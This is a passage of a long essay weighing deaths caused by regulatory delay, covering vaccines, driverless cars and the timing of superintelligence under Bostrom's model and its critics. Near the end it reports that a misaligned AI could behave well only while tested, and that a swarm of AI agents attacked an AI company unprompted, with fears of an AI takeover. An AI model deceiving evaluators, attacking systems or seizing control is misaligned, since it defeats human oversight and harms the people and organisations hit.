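*The first rotavirus vaccine and the politics of acceptable risk* (2012), a history based on meeting transcripts and interviews, finds that American officials considered both the risk of obstruction and the need to preserve public confidence in vaccination generally during several unrelated scares. They foresaw that the withdrawal would affect other countries, though they did not intend it to. Any gain in confidence helped American vaccination programmes, but the withdrawal mostly harmed children in other countries.

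### Authorising the COVID-19 vaccines

On 9 November 2020 Pfizer announced that its COVID-19 vaccine worked. Britain authorised it after 23 days, on 2 December, and the United States after 32 days, on 11 December. For the first 11 of those 32 days Pfizer was still collecting safety data that the FDA had asked for, so the American review took three weeks.

Some critics say the delay began before the announcement. Marginal Revolution's *How many lives were lost because of the vaccines holdup?* (2022) quotes an account that Pfizer had planned to consider applying after 32 infections among its trial volunteers but waited until it had 94. The economist Garett Jones claimed that releasing the vaccine a few weeks earlier would probably have saved at least 100,000 American lives. Hot Air's *How many Americans died because the FDA delayed the COVID vaccines* (2022) quotes a journalist who wrote a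 book about the vaccine race. He replied that Jones's figure assumes a delay of six to eight weeks, that the FDA could hardly have finished more than a week sooner, and that nobody knows how many doses Pfizer would have had in October.

The safety data are also a problem for Jones's claim. Pfizer had its efficacy result 11 days before it had enough safety data, so an efficacy result in October would not have brought the application forward unless the FDA had also accepted shorter follow-up. The FDA could have done so, but critics would then need to defend the shorter follow-up as well as the smaller number of infections.

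In Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Math of FDA Delay* (2020), the economist Alex Tabarrok estimates that each day of delay caused about 2,000 deaths, the number of people then dying daily, so the nine days between the British and American decisions caused 18,000. Marginal Revolution's *How many lives will be saved if the FDA had moved faster?* (2020) uses the same rate to estimate that delaying the FDA's December meeting by a month would have caused 60,000 deaths, or 14,000 a week. Both calculations assume that each day of delay causes the same number of deaths, which may be roughly true of heart disease but not of an epidemic.

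### When each week costs more than the last

Suppose 100,000 people caught a disease in the past two weeks, new infections double every two weeks without a vaccine and halve every two weeks with one, and 0.5% of infected people die. If vaccination starts now, there will be 50,000 infections in the next two weeks, then 25,000, and so on, for a total of 100,000. If it starts two weeks from now, there will be 200,000 infections during the wait and another 200,000 as the epidemic shrinks.

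| Wait | Future infections | Deaths added by the last two weeks of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | – |
| Two weeks | 400,000 | 1,500 |
| Four weeks | 1,000,000 | 3,000 |

The epidemic currently kills 500 people every two weeks. A reviewer who used that rate to estimate the deaths caused by delay would underestimate them by a factor of three for the first two weeks and six for the next two. Delay adds infections and leaves a larger epidemic for the vaccine to bring down.

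*When and How to Lift the Lockdown?* (2020) estimates from a model of Britain's first wave that locking down a week earlier would have saved 13,827 lives by early May, and that locking down a week later would have led to 22,405 more deaths. A lockdown cuts infections much faster than a vaccination campaign does, so the figures for delaying a vaccine would differ.

Infections cannot keep doubling, because the disease runs out of people to infect. In the model from *Optimizing infectious disease mitigation under dynamic conditions* (2025), the total cost keeps rising with delay but always stays below the cost of an uncontrolled epidemic. A week's delay after a wave has passed may do little harm.

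Later modelling of the actual vaccination campaigns suggests that the benefit of starting earlier depended heavily on the timing of the wave. In Britain, starting 30 days earlier would have prevented about 10,000 deaths by July 2021, and starting 90 days earlier would have prevented 48,000. The second and third months would have saved an average of about 19,000 lives each, nearly twice as many as the first, because infections were already climbing steeply in December and a campaign that began only a month earlier would still have reached few people before the peak. In the United States, starting 30 days earlier would have saved about 53,000 lives, or 12,000 a week, which is close to the simple estimate. Starting 90 days earlier would have saved only 130,000, partly because fewer doses would have been available.

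Estimates for other campaigns rest on different assumptions. *Impacts of a delayed and slow-paced vaccination on cases and deaths* finds that Rio de Janeiro would have had about 31,700 fewer deaths if it had started 30 days earlier and vaccinated about 25% faster, so only part of that reduction comes from the earlier start. *Estimating the impact of implementation and timing of the COVID-19 vaccination programme* finds that an earlier start would have saved 47,000 people across Brazil. The national figure covers only people over 60 and the protection they got from their own vaccinations, while the Rio model also includes reduced transmission. Neither figure can be converted into a number of deaths per week of delay that would apply elsewhere.

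Northwestern University's *New study suggests more U.S. lives could have been saved by authorizing* (2023) reports that faster use of booster doses would have saved 29,000 Americans. The United States authorised boosters about two months after Israel. Dividing the estimate by that delay gives about 3,600 lives a week, but this overstates the regulator's share because the estimate also assumes that Americans would have taken boosters as quickly and as widely as Israelis did.

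### What people do without a vaccine

These counts cover only deaths from the disease. Mulligan argues that people who can't get a vaccine protect themselves in other ways, which nobody has to prove safe or effective. School districts closed schools, which set back children's learning and, in his view, did little to stop infections. About 20% of American adults put off or skipped medical appointments for serious problems.

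He estimates the cost of a six-month delay at $0.47 trillion, counting only deaths and valuing each at $2.1 million because most victims were old or ill. He then adds the cost of people avoiding one another. If a vaccine would have raised private production by 5% and halved deaths, the total is $1.11 trillion, including $0.85 trillion from avoidance. Other plausible assumptions give totals from $0.68 trillion to $2.05 trillion. Scaled down to the FDA's three-week review, the $1.11 trillion estimate becomes about $130 billion.

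The 5% is an assumption, and people would have kept avoiding each other for months while they waited for the vaccine. The FDA also didn't close any schools. Mulligan accepts that one might blame the districts, but says that a regulator has to weigh its decisions in the world as it is, and many districts would not reopen until teachers were vaccinated. This is sound, because the do-nothing baseline should describe what people will actually do after a refusal.

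Mulligan's other example is the painkiller OxyContin. In 2010 the FDA pursued a plan to replace it with a version that was harder to crush or dissolve, and several studies found that many users moved to heroin and then illegal fentanyl. Substitutes can also reduce the harm of a refusal, as propranolol did for Americans who couldn't get newer beta blockers.

### The Johnson & Johnson pause

On 13 April 2021 the CDC and FDA told doctors to stop using Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine, which the FDA had authorised in February. Six women aged 18 to 48, out of almost seven million people vaccinated, had developed dangerous blood clots together with low levels of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form. One had died. After ten days, the agencies allowed vaccination to resume with a warning.

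No ordinary trial would have found this side effect. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a harm that affects one person in N, researchers must vaccinate about 3N people. That means 30,000 babies for RotaShield's obstructions and three million people for clots that affect about one in a million. Requiring more evidence before approval would not have helped at any realistic trial size, so the only protection was to monitor patients after approval and be willing to stop using the vaccine.

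The pause probably led to few missed doses, because Americans could get two other vaccines. *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)* notes that supply was outpacing demand within six months of the first vaccinations. People who wanted a single dose, or whom health workers could reach only once, were at greater risk of missing vaccination.

Whether the pause put people off vaccination is harder to establish, and the answer may depend on the method. Mishra and Dexter (2024), in *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause*, surveyed unvaccinated Americans and found gaps in their understanding of what the CDC had said. They estimated the effect on reluctance by asking people what they would have thought in other circumstances, which people may not know. Jain and Lorgelly (2022), in *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca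 COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe*, compared vaccination in European countries that paused a similar vaccine over similar clots with vaccination in countries that did not, and found no statistically significant effect. Records of doses are better evidence than hypothetical answers, but the European result may not hold for the United States, where different vaccines were available.

Defenders of the pause argue that it protects confidence in every later approval. If officials will stop a vaccine over six cases in seven million, people have more reason to trust the vaccines those officials allow. Supporters of a slower approval in 2020 similarly feared that a vaccine that failed or caused harm would make people distrust all the others. Econlib, an economics site that opposed the delay, describes the cardiologist Eric Topol's campaign to stop President Trump from pushing the FDA into a premature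 release.

The break-even rule can include this cost. Let T be the harm that follows when a bad approval makes people refuse other, good products:

approve when p/(1 − p) > (H + T)/B

If other vaccines will save 100,000 people and a bad approval makes 1% of those people refuse them, T is 1,000 deaths, which could easily exceed the direct harm. There is some evidence that T is real. Worries that companies had rushed the COVID-19 vaccines were a major reason people refused them. *A qualitative assessment of factors influencing acceptance of a new rotavirus vaccine* describes the memory of RotaShield as a possible barrier to acceptance when RotaTeq was introduced.

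But nobody has a good estimate of T, so an official can assume a value large enough to justify almost any refusal. Refusals and pauses can also damage trust. People who hear about clots but not how rare they are may avoid vaccines altogether, and people who lost relatives during a long review may stop believing that the regulator is on their side. Mulligan makes a similar point about school districts, whose reputations suffered when they turned to poor substitutes for a vaccine. A fair calculation would subtract any trust a refusal loses from the trust it protects.

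### Infecting volunteers on purpose

In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers wait for volunteers to catch the disease. Pfizer enrolled over 40,000 people in its Covid-19 vaccine trial and waited months for 94 infections. In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately expose a few volunteers to the virus. *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* proposed such trials in 2020, with healthy volunteers aged 20 to 45 who lived where they were likely to catch the virus anyway.

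The risk to the volunteers was small compared with the potential benefit of an earlier vaccine. If 200 people had each faced a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, the expected number of deaths would have been 0.02. At 2,000 deaths a day, a trial with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of bringing the vaccine forward by one day would save an expected two lives. Volunteers can also consent to the risk. But if one had died, the victim would have been identifiable, and the death might have damaged trust in the vaccine.

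The stronger objection is that a challenge trial might have saved no time. Two doses, a wait for immunity and a period of exposure take about eight weeks, compared with the 15 weeks between the start of Pfizer's main trial and its announcement. But researchers first have to manufacture the virus to medical standards and find a dose that infects most unvaccinated volunteers without making them too ill. The result would also have applied only to healthy young adults, not to the old people most likely to die. Pfizer was waiting for safety data in November, so a faster efficacy result would have helped only if the company had started its large safety trial sooner or the FDA had accepted less follow-up.

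Britain did run a challenge study, which *Human challenge models for vaccine development* describes as the only one set up during a pandemic. The government commissioned it in 2020, but the first volunteers did not take part until March 2021, three months after vaccination had begun. It tested the method, not a vaccine. *Temporal dynamics of antigen-specific T cell expansion in primary SARS-CoV-2 infection* reports that 18 of the 34 volunteers analysed developed a sustained infection, mostly with mild symptoms. None became seriously unwell, though 34 people are far too few to rule out a rare serious harm. *Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study* reports that, over a year of follow-up, infected volunteers did slightly worse than the others on tests of memory and thinking.

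With an infection rate like that, a vaccine trial could be very small. If 11 of 20 unvaccinated volunteers became infected and only 1 of 20 vaccinated ones did, luck alone would produce so large a difference only about once in a thousand trials. In 2020 most of the work of preparing the virus, finding the dose and settling the ethical questions still had to be done, but a country that had already done it could learn early in its next epidemic whether a vaccine worked.

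## Driverless cars and the wait for a safer version

Unlike a vaccine, a driverless car may get safer through use, because its developers can correct its software based on what happens on the road. A government that keeps the cars off the road until they are safer may therefore delay the improvement it is waiting for.

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American policy research organisation, estimated in *The Enemy of Good* (2017) how many lives could be lost by waiting for safer driverless cars. They compared allowing the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

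### The RAND model

The model estimates yearly road deaths with and without driverless cars. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, explain that it does not predict how the technology will develop. The user has to supply the growth in traffic without driverless cars, the future safety of ordinary cars, the timing and extent of adoption, the extra travel that driverless cars cause, their safety at first and later, and how far older ones can be upgraded. Leaving out extra travel, the core of the calculation is

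lives saved in a year = D × f × s

D is the number of people who would die on the roads that year without driverless cars, f is the share of miles that driverless cars drive, and s is how much safer they are, as a fraction. Extra travel can outweigh the safety gain at first. If a car is 10% safer per mile but its owner travels more than 11% further, the total risk goes up.

Kalra and Groves ran the model for 500 possible futures. In the long term, the 10% policy saved more lives in all of them, often more than half a million. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) quotes the study as saying that the policy also saved more lives in the short term under "nearly all conditions". RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) says only "most". The 500 futures are combinations of assumptions,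 so these results do not make it certain that early permission would save lives. Kalra's husband was president of a company developing driverless vehicles, although RAND says he had no influence on the study.

### What the result depends on

RAND illustrates the study with two of these futures. In the first, cars go on sale in 2020 when they are 10% safer than human drivers. They become 90% safer by 2035, drive 80% of all miles after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040. These cars spread faster, reaching 80% of miles in 30 years, but save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

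A simplified version of the calculation comes close to both totals. It assumes that adoption and safety rise in straight lines and that 52,500 people a year would die without driverless cars. That is well above the roughly 37,000 deaths in 2016 because RAND's example assumes that Americans will travel more. The same calculation can show what happens under other assumptions.

| Policy | What happens | Lives saved by 2070 |
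|---|---|---|
| Permit in 2020 | Cars become 90% safer by 2035 | 1,100,000 |
| Wait | Cars become 90% safer by 2040 | 570,000 |
| Wait | Cars become 90% safer by 2035 anyway | 760,000 |
| Permit in 2020 | Cars never get more than 10% safer | 130,000 |
| Permit in 2020 | A crash stops everything until 2040, then cars restart at 10% safer | 390,000 |

Faster learning on the road explains only part of the advantage of early permission. If developers could reach 90% by 2035 without selling any cars, the gap between the two policies would shrink by about a third. The rest comes from people starting to switch to safer cars 15 years sooner.

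But early permission saves more lives only if the cars keep improving after their release. If they stay 10% safer while a stricter policy would have produced cars that are 90% safer, waiting saves over four times as many lives. Early cars would have to be about 45% safer throughout to match the waiting policy. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) had already argued for early entry, provided developers used it to improve the cars quickly.

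The engineer Koopman argues in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that regulators usually order recalls for specific defects, so a car that has none but drives only passably could stay on the road indefinitely. A government could address this by granting temporary permits and raising the standard at each renewal.

Waiting looks far worse under the opposite assumption, that developers cannot reach 90% without large fleets on public roads. A regulator who insists on 90% will then wait forever, and the policy will save nobody. Kalra and Groves think test fleets with a human supervisor in each car gather experience too slowly, but such fleets do let developers learn something before they get full permission.

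Most of the benefit also comes late. In the simplified calculation, early permission saves fewer than a hundred people in its first year, and about three quarters of the 1.1 million lives are saved after 2045. RAND's figures depend mostly on a forecast of how people will travel in the 2050s and 2060s, whereas the beta-blocker figures estimated deaths that had already happened.

### The Cruise crash

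Groves worried that an early death might turn the public against the technology. *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They're Perfected, Report Says* (Said, 2017) quotes him: "Maybe the whole technology would get put on ice for 20 years." The last row of the table shows such a case, in which development also stops and early permission saves about 180,000 fewer lives than waiting would.

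If early permission could lead only to this halt or to RAND's successful early launch, it would save more lives on average than waiting unless the chance of a halt was above about 75%. This calculation favors waiting because it leaves out the chance that a crash could also stop cars that arrived in 2040. Kalra and Groves nevertheless suggest a standard between 10% safer and nearly perfect. This makes sense if a slightly safer car takes only a little longer to develop and is much less likely to cause a backlash.

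In October 2023, a vehicle in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car dragged the pedestrian and probably made the injuries worse. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) write in *Rise of the machines* that this crash and one in 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down the programmes involved.

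Driverless cars kept expanding in San Francisco, where the crash had happened. Waymo, a competitor that began as Google's self-driving car project, drove about 70,000 miles in the city without a human driver in 2022 and 13.5 million in 2024. The loss of trust was therefore much narrower than the one some officials feared from a bad vaccine.

But two crashes are weak evidence. Waymo might have grown faster without them, and a crash that killed several children might have had a much wider effect. A company can also lose the confidence of regulators and investors because of how it handles a crash, so the public's reaction to the injury may not fully explain the end of Cruise's programme.

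### Waymo's safety record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is about 3 crashes instead of 58, a difference that luck cannot plausibly explain. It also reports 82% fewer crashes causing any injury, or about 183 instead of 1,024. Waymo's researchers have published their methods in peer-reviewed journals, with data from up to 56.7 million miles, and the company uses the same methods for its newer totals.

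Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is independent of Waymo, compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers. Until June 2025, companies had to report even trivial bumps involving driverless cars, while human drivers often report nothing, so the researchers read each account and counted only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The judgements about which crashes to count are subjective, and the study has not yet been peer reviewed.

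Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the data covered few miles. The San Francisco figure may understate the benefit because IIHS compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area. Waymo's own comparison adjusts for the dense districts where its cars do most of their driving and where people crash more often.

These results put Waymo's cars between the two strict standards in the RAND study, at least for injuries. The study's comparison did not include Waymo's approach, which was to begin with a small service in one city and expand over several years. Regulators could watch the early results before there were many cars on the road.

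Waymo's record offers less support for the idea that the cars keep learning. Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers after about 170 million miles, and the same figure after 271 million. The cars may have little left to learn about avoiding such crashes. Almost half of the remaining injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, and Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rarely hit the vehicle in front. Usually another driver hits the Waymo from behind, and better software can do only so much to prevent that.

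### Deaths are still too rare to compare

None of this shows how much Waymo reduces deaths. The company counts deaths together with serious injuries. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in their data, but the US has roughly one road death per 80 million miles driven, so one would expect fewer than one death over 50 million miles. Even over 271 million miles one would expect only three or four, and the death rate on city streets may differ from the national average.

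In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated that developers would need to drive their cars hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability as measured by deaths and injuries. If human drivers average one death per 80 million miles, a company's cars would have to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no worse. Showing that they were 10% better would take tens of billions of miles. A regulator therefore could not use deaths in test driving to confirm that a car met RAND's lower standard before allowing it on sale. Injuries are a useful substitute because they are more common, but a car could in principle prevent many minor crashes and still cause a few terrible ones.

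Koopman complains that the industry claims success before it has enough data on deaths. He also points out that any software update can make past results a poor guide to the future. Comparing a new car with average drivers makes it look better, he adds, because the average includes drunk drivers and old cars without modern safety features. If a sober driver in a new car had half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's rate would be 64% lower than that driver's, instead of 82% lower than the average. The right comparison depends on who would otherwise have driven the passengers. For most trips that might be an average driver, but for some it would be a sober taxi driver.

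The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes two other limits of the IIHS study. Waymo's driverless cars stayed off freeways during the study period, and freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. The cars also often travel empty, so there are fewer people in them to injure, but that cannot explain why Waymo reports 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. The cities in Waymo's data have little snow, and Quartz (2026) adds that Waymo's cars use only roads the company has already mapped. The results also don't show how safe other companies' cars are, and most of those companies publish little or no information about how far their cars drive.

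### Grounds for refusing a permit

Waymo estimates that its cars, driving 4 million miles a week, prevent about one serious-injury crash every eight days. If a city delayed a fleet a tenth of that size, about one more such crash would happen every 80 days. This assumes that every driverless mile replaces a mile of average human driving. The number of extra crashes would be lower if some passengers would otherwise have taken a train, or if the cars drive long distances empty between trips.

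In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the head of an association of American state highway safety officials complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless but quietly accept the deaths that human drivers cause. Koopman does not ask for flawless cars, and he agrees that a car at least as safe as human drivers on average should not be held back until its average improves. But he thinks regulators should also refuse cars that break traffic laws without good reason or shift risk onto vulnerable people.

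He imagines that driverless cars cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that every victim is a child on a marked crossing, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. Most people would object, partly because of the bad headlines but also because many of those children would have lived if people had still been driving. The students in Ritov and Baron's vaccine experiment objected to side effects for the same reason. Yet a regulator who banned the cars would accept 30,000 more deaths a year to prevent this pattern of deaths. It would be better to require the company to fix the fault quickly and to keep the cars away from schools until then.

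Waymo's figures suggest that its cars have not shifted risk onto pedestrians and cyclists overall. But injury rates can miss the incidents Koopman worries about, such as cars blocking fire engines or passing stopped school buses, because most of these may do no harm. Federal investigators are also examining a crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. A city could reasonably delay a permit until a company had dealt with such problems, provided it compared their risk with the crashes the delay would allow.

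Bailey and Erickson (2019), in *Selling AI*, object that claims about lives saved draw attention away from other ways to make roads safer. If a city will introduce automatic speed enforcement anyway, the baseline without driverless cars should include it, which would leave fewer deaths for the cars to prevent. But a city that refuses the cars cannot count the benefits of safety measures it has no plans to introduce.

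## Slowing the development of advanced AI

Some researchers want governments to slow or stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost every intellectual task. A city can take driverless cars off the road if they turn out to be dangerous, but these researchers fear that nobody could do the same with superintelligence. If the researchers are wrong about the danger, the delay could hold back medical advances that would have saved many millions of people.

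Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the fullest case for counting the deaths that occur during a delay. Bostrom is a philosopher known for his warnings about human extinction, and his working paper shocked some of his admirers. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and he argues that superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. The operation might kill her at once, but without it she faces a small risk of death every day and will eventually die. He prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which other writers have used, because a person can safely decline to play Russian roulette.

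### Forty years or 1,400

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. Let x be the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching increases life expectancy if

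(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97%. This is the break-even rule with a possible benefit of 1,360 years and a possible harm of 40.

Because the medical benefits are very uncertain, Bostrom also considers a launch that adds only 20 years to the average life, which lowers the highest acceptable risk of extinction to 33%. In his model, a 10% chance of the larger benefit of 1,400 years, with no gain otherwise, would justify a 77% risk, and even a 1% chance would justify a 25% risk.

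These figures are so high because, in the model, the thousandth extra year is worth as much as the first. Bostrom grants that most people don't value years this way, since few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. In later versions of the model, he uses a curve from health economics on which each further year is worth a little less. Someone whose preferences fit that curve would refuse the coin flip, but would still accept a 93% risk of death for a chance to live 1,400 more years instead of 40. The research behind the curve almost certainly didn't test how people feel about living for a thousand years, so applying it here is a very large extrapolation.

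### When waiting pays

Most people who worry about superintelligence would rather launch it later than never. Waiting gives researchers time to make it safer, but some people die in the meantime.

Suppose that a woman wants the best possible chance of living to see a successful launch. She dies at a rate of m per year. A launch today would end in disaster with probability P, and safety research reduces P at a proportional rate of r per year. Her chance of seeing a success is

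(chance that she is still alive) × (1 − P)

While she waits, the first factor shrinks at the rate m. The risk P falls by rP a year, so 1 − P grows by the same amount, which is a proportional rate of rP/(1 − P). Her overall chance improves as long as the second factor grows faster than the first one shrinks, so she should

wait while rP/(1 − P) > m

The two rates are equal when P = m/(m + r), and at that point she should stop waiting.

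An average of 40 remaining years of life corresponds to a death rate of 1/40, or 2.5% a year. If the risk of disaster falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when that risk reaches 0.025/0.125, or 20%. Starting from 50%, the risk takes ln(2.5)/0.1 years, or about nine, to fall that far.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk is at or below | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 90% |
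|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 56% | None | 24 years |
| 5% | 33% | 8 years | 20 years |
| 10% | 20% | 9 years | 15 years |
| 20% | 11% | 7.5 years | 10 years |
| 50% | 5% | 5 years | 6 years |

With a starting risk of 50%, the best wait is longest at an intermediate rate of progress. If the risk falls by only 2% a year, deaths during the delay outweigh the improvement in the chance of success, so waiting is not worthwhile. If the risk falls by 50% a year, waiting is well worthwhile at first, but the risk soon becomes so low that further delay gains little. If researchers could halve the risk every month, the best wait would be about seven months.

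This rule simplifies Bostrom's model, which also gives some value to the years people live before the launch. The simplification makes little difference in the main example, where his formula gives a wait of 9.4 years, but it matters more at extreme risks. If safety research achieved nothing and the risk were 99%, the best choice would still be to launch under the simple rule, but never to launch under Bostrom's model.

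Bostrom's own results follow the same pattern. When the risk is low, his model recommends launching as soon as possible, or after a couple of months if safety is improving exceptionally fast. Higher risks justify longer waits, though usually less than ten years unless the risk is very high and progress is slow. Häggström points out with alarm in *Full speed ahead!* that the model sometimes recommends launching immediately at a 95% risk of extinction. This happens when safety research achieves almost nothing, so waiting can't help, and the risk is still below the 97% limit.

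The death rate in these calculations is too high for the near future. In a world of about 8.2 billion people, a rate of 2.5% would mean 205 million deaths a year, over three times the 62 million that Bostrom's daily figure is based on. The actual rate is about 0.76%, because much of the world's population is young. With that rate, the simple rule gives a launch when the risk has fallen to 7%, which takes about 20 years from a start of 50%. The best wait is probably somewhat shorter, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they grow older, but it is still well over nine years.

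### A short pause before full deployment

Bostrom calculates the wait under several other assumptions. If people value a benefit 3% less for each year they wait for it, the wait in his main example lengthens from 9.4 years to about 11. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now, the wait shortens to under seven years.

A more important change is to let the rate of safety progress vary. Before an extremely capable system exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Bostrom expects very rapid progress in the first few weeks or months after they have the system itself, as they test it and use it in their work. He then expects progress to be fairly fast for about a year, slower for several years and very slow after that.

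Under the waiting rule, the gains and losses from waiting are equal when the risk is 20% and falling by 10% a year, and the death rate is 2.5%. If the risk fell ten times as fast once the system was finished, a short wait would gain ten times as much as it lost, which favours a pause at that stage. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In his models, the best policy is usually to pause for a few months or years at this point, and in some it includes speeding up development beforehand to get there sooner.

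But he assumes the burst of progress instead of deriving it from evidence. If researchers learned little from the finished system that they had not already learned from earlier ones, the case for hurrying to build it would be much weaker. A company in a close race might also be unable to stop once it had a system worth billions. Bostrom acknowledges that the leading company can pause alone only while its lead lasts, and that in 2026 any such lead was a few months.

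He warns that other kinds of pause could do more harm than good. A national ban with an exemption for the military might push research into secret weapons programmes. If chips and algorithms kept improving while a ban held back the most advanced systems, AI could advance explosively once the ban ended. A pause could also come so early that it achieved nothing and made people unwilling to try another. For these reasons, he says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

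### Future generations

Bostrom's calculations cover only people who are already alive. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003) he instead counted everyone who might ever live, which can justify a very long delay if the delay makes extinction less likely. If humanity could otherwise flourish for a billion years, a year's delay loses a billionth of that future, while lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves a hundredth of it, so the reduction in risk would be worth a delay of ten million years.

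The waiting rule still works on this view, but m becomes the yearly chance that something else wipes out humanity. If that chance is 0.1% and the risk from superintelligence starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is after 39 years, when the risk has fallen to about 1%. Whether to wait about one decade or about four therefore depends largely on whether we count people who do not yet exist.

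Bostrom says he has left future generations for later work. He has told critics that he would not endorse the narrower view all things considered, but thinks it could be part of a more complex one. He has also argued that governments give little weight to people who may be born in the distant future. Häggström predicted this kind of defence and does not accept it. He thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing which half of the problem to publish first, and he dreads the paper reaching policymakers who take it literally.

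People alive today may care about more than how long and how well they live. Bostrom discusses concern for relatives and suggests that it roughly cancels out, because some grandparents would wait for their grandchildren's sake while some grandchildren would hurry for their grandparents' sake. Häggström replies that he also cares about people not yet born, a preference that Bostrom's discussion leaves out. This is a strong objection even to a calculation that covers only the living, because if they would give up some years of their own lives to keep humanity from dying out, a faithful account of their interests has to include that.

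### Consent

A heart patient can refuse an operation, but a commenter on *The costs of caution*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, compares AI development to a flight that everyone is forced to board. Häggström complains that Bostrom has "not a word about consent". He does not insist on unanimous consent, which would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first.

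According to Bostrom, people with a higher chance of dying soon should want AI launched earlier. If the risk from launching is 50% and falls by 10% a year, someone with a 10% chance of dying each year should want to launch today. Someone with a 0.5% chance should want to wait about 23 years, or somewhat less, since her chance of dying will rise as she ages. Bostrom argues that old, sick and poor people generally have the most to gain from an early launch, and that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off should therefore move faster.

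But that is a reason to give their interests more weight, which is different from asking anyone's permission. One problem with Häggström's majority vote is that a vote to wait would also bind the dying people who wanted to take the chance. Jessica Flanigan makes the same complaint about drug regulation. But a regulator could let a dying patient try a drug without exposing her neighbours to it, while anyone who launches superintelligence exposes everybody to the risk.

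### A mistake that nobody could correct

Bostrom answers the objection that extinction is permanent by arguing that ordinary deaths are permanent too, and that everyone now alive will die if nothing changes. His model already counts extinction as the loss of every living person's remaining years, so an extra penalty for irreversibility would count those years twice.

This answers the objection only if P is known. If P is uncertain, waiting has the advantage of leaving the choice open. Wrongly waiting for a year may lose up to 62 million lives, but people can still launch the following year with better information. If they launch because they think the risk is 5% when it is really 50%, they may never get to revise the estimate.

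Bostrom partly addresses this problem by adding safety tests to the model. The starting risk could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, all equally likely. Researchers run a test each time they reduce the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. Under the best policy, they wait longer after failures, and they typically launch within a year or two if the system is fairly safe. But Bostrom notes that such tests can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. The tests also work only if a dangerous system doesn't deliberately behave well while researchers are watching, and Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence probably could hide its intentions.

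Drug regulation improved partly because people survived its failures. *‘I told you so’ will be too late*, a Financial Times column published in The Irish Times, notes that Britain regulated drugs more strictly after thalidomide. The columnist thinks a survivable AI disaster might have the same effect, but supports slowing AI development because the first disaster might not be survivable.

### An extra year or two

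Häggström had feared that Bostrom's paper would encourage Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, to press ahead. In September 2026 Amodei instead called for a slowdown, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI systems were helping to build their successors, which was speeding up progress, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

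Amodei takes the cost of delay seriously. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But he believes "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would check that they did. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Bostrom uses the same logic to argue for pausing late, although he would start later than Amodei, once the most capable system exists.

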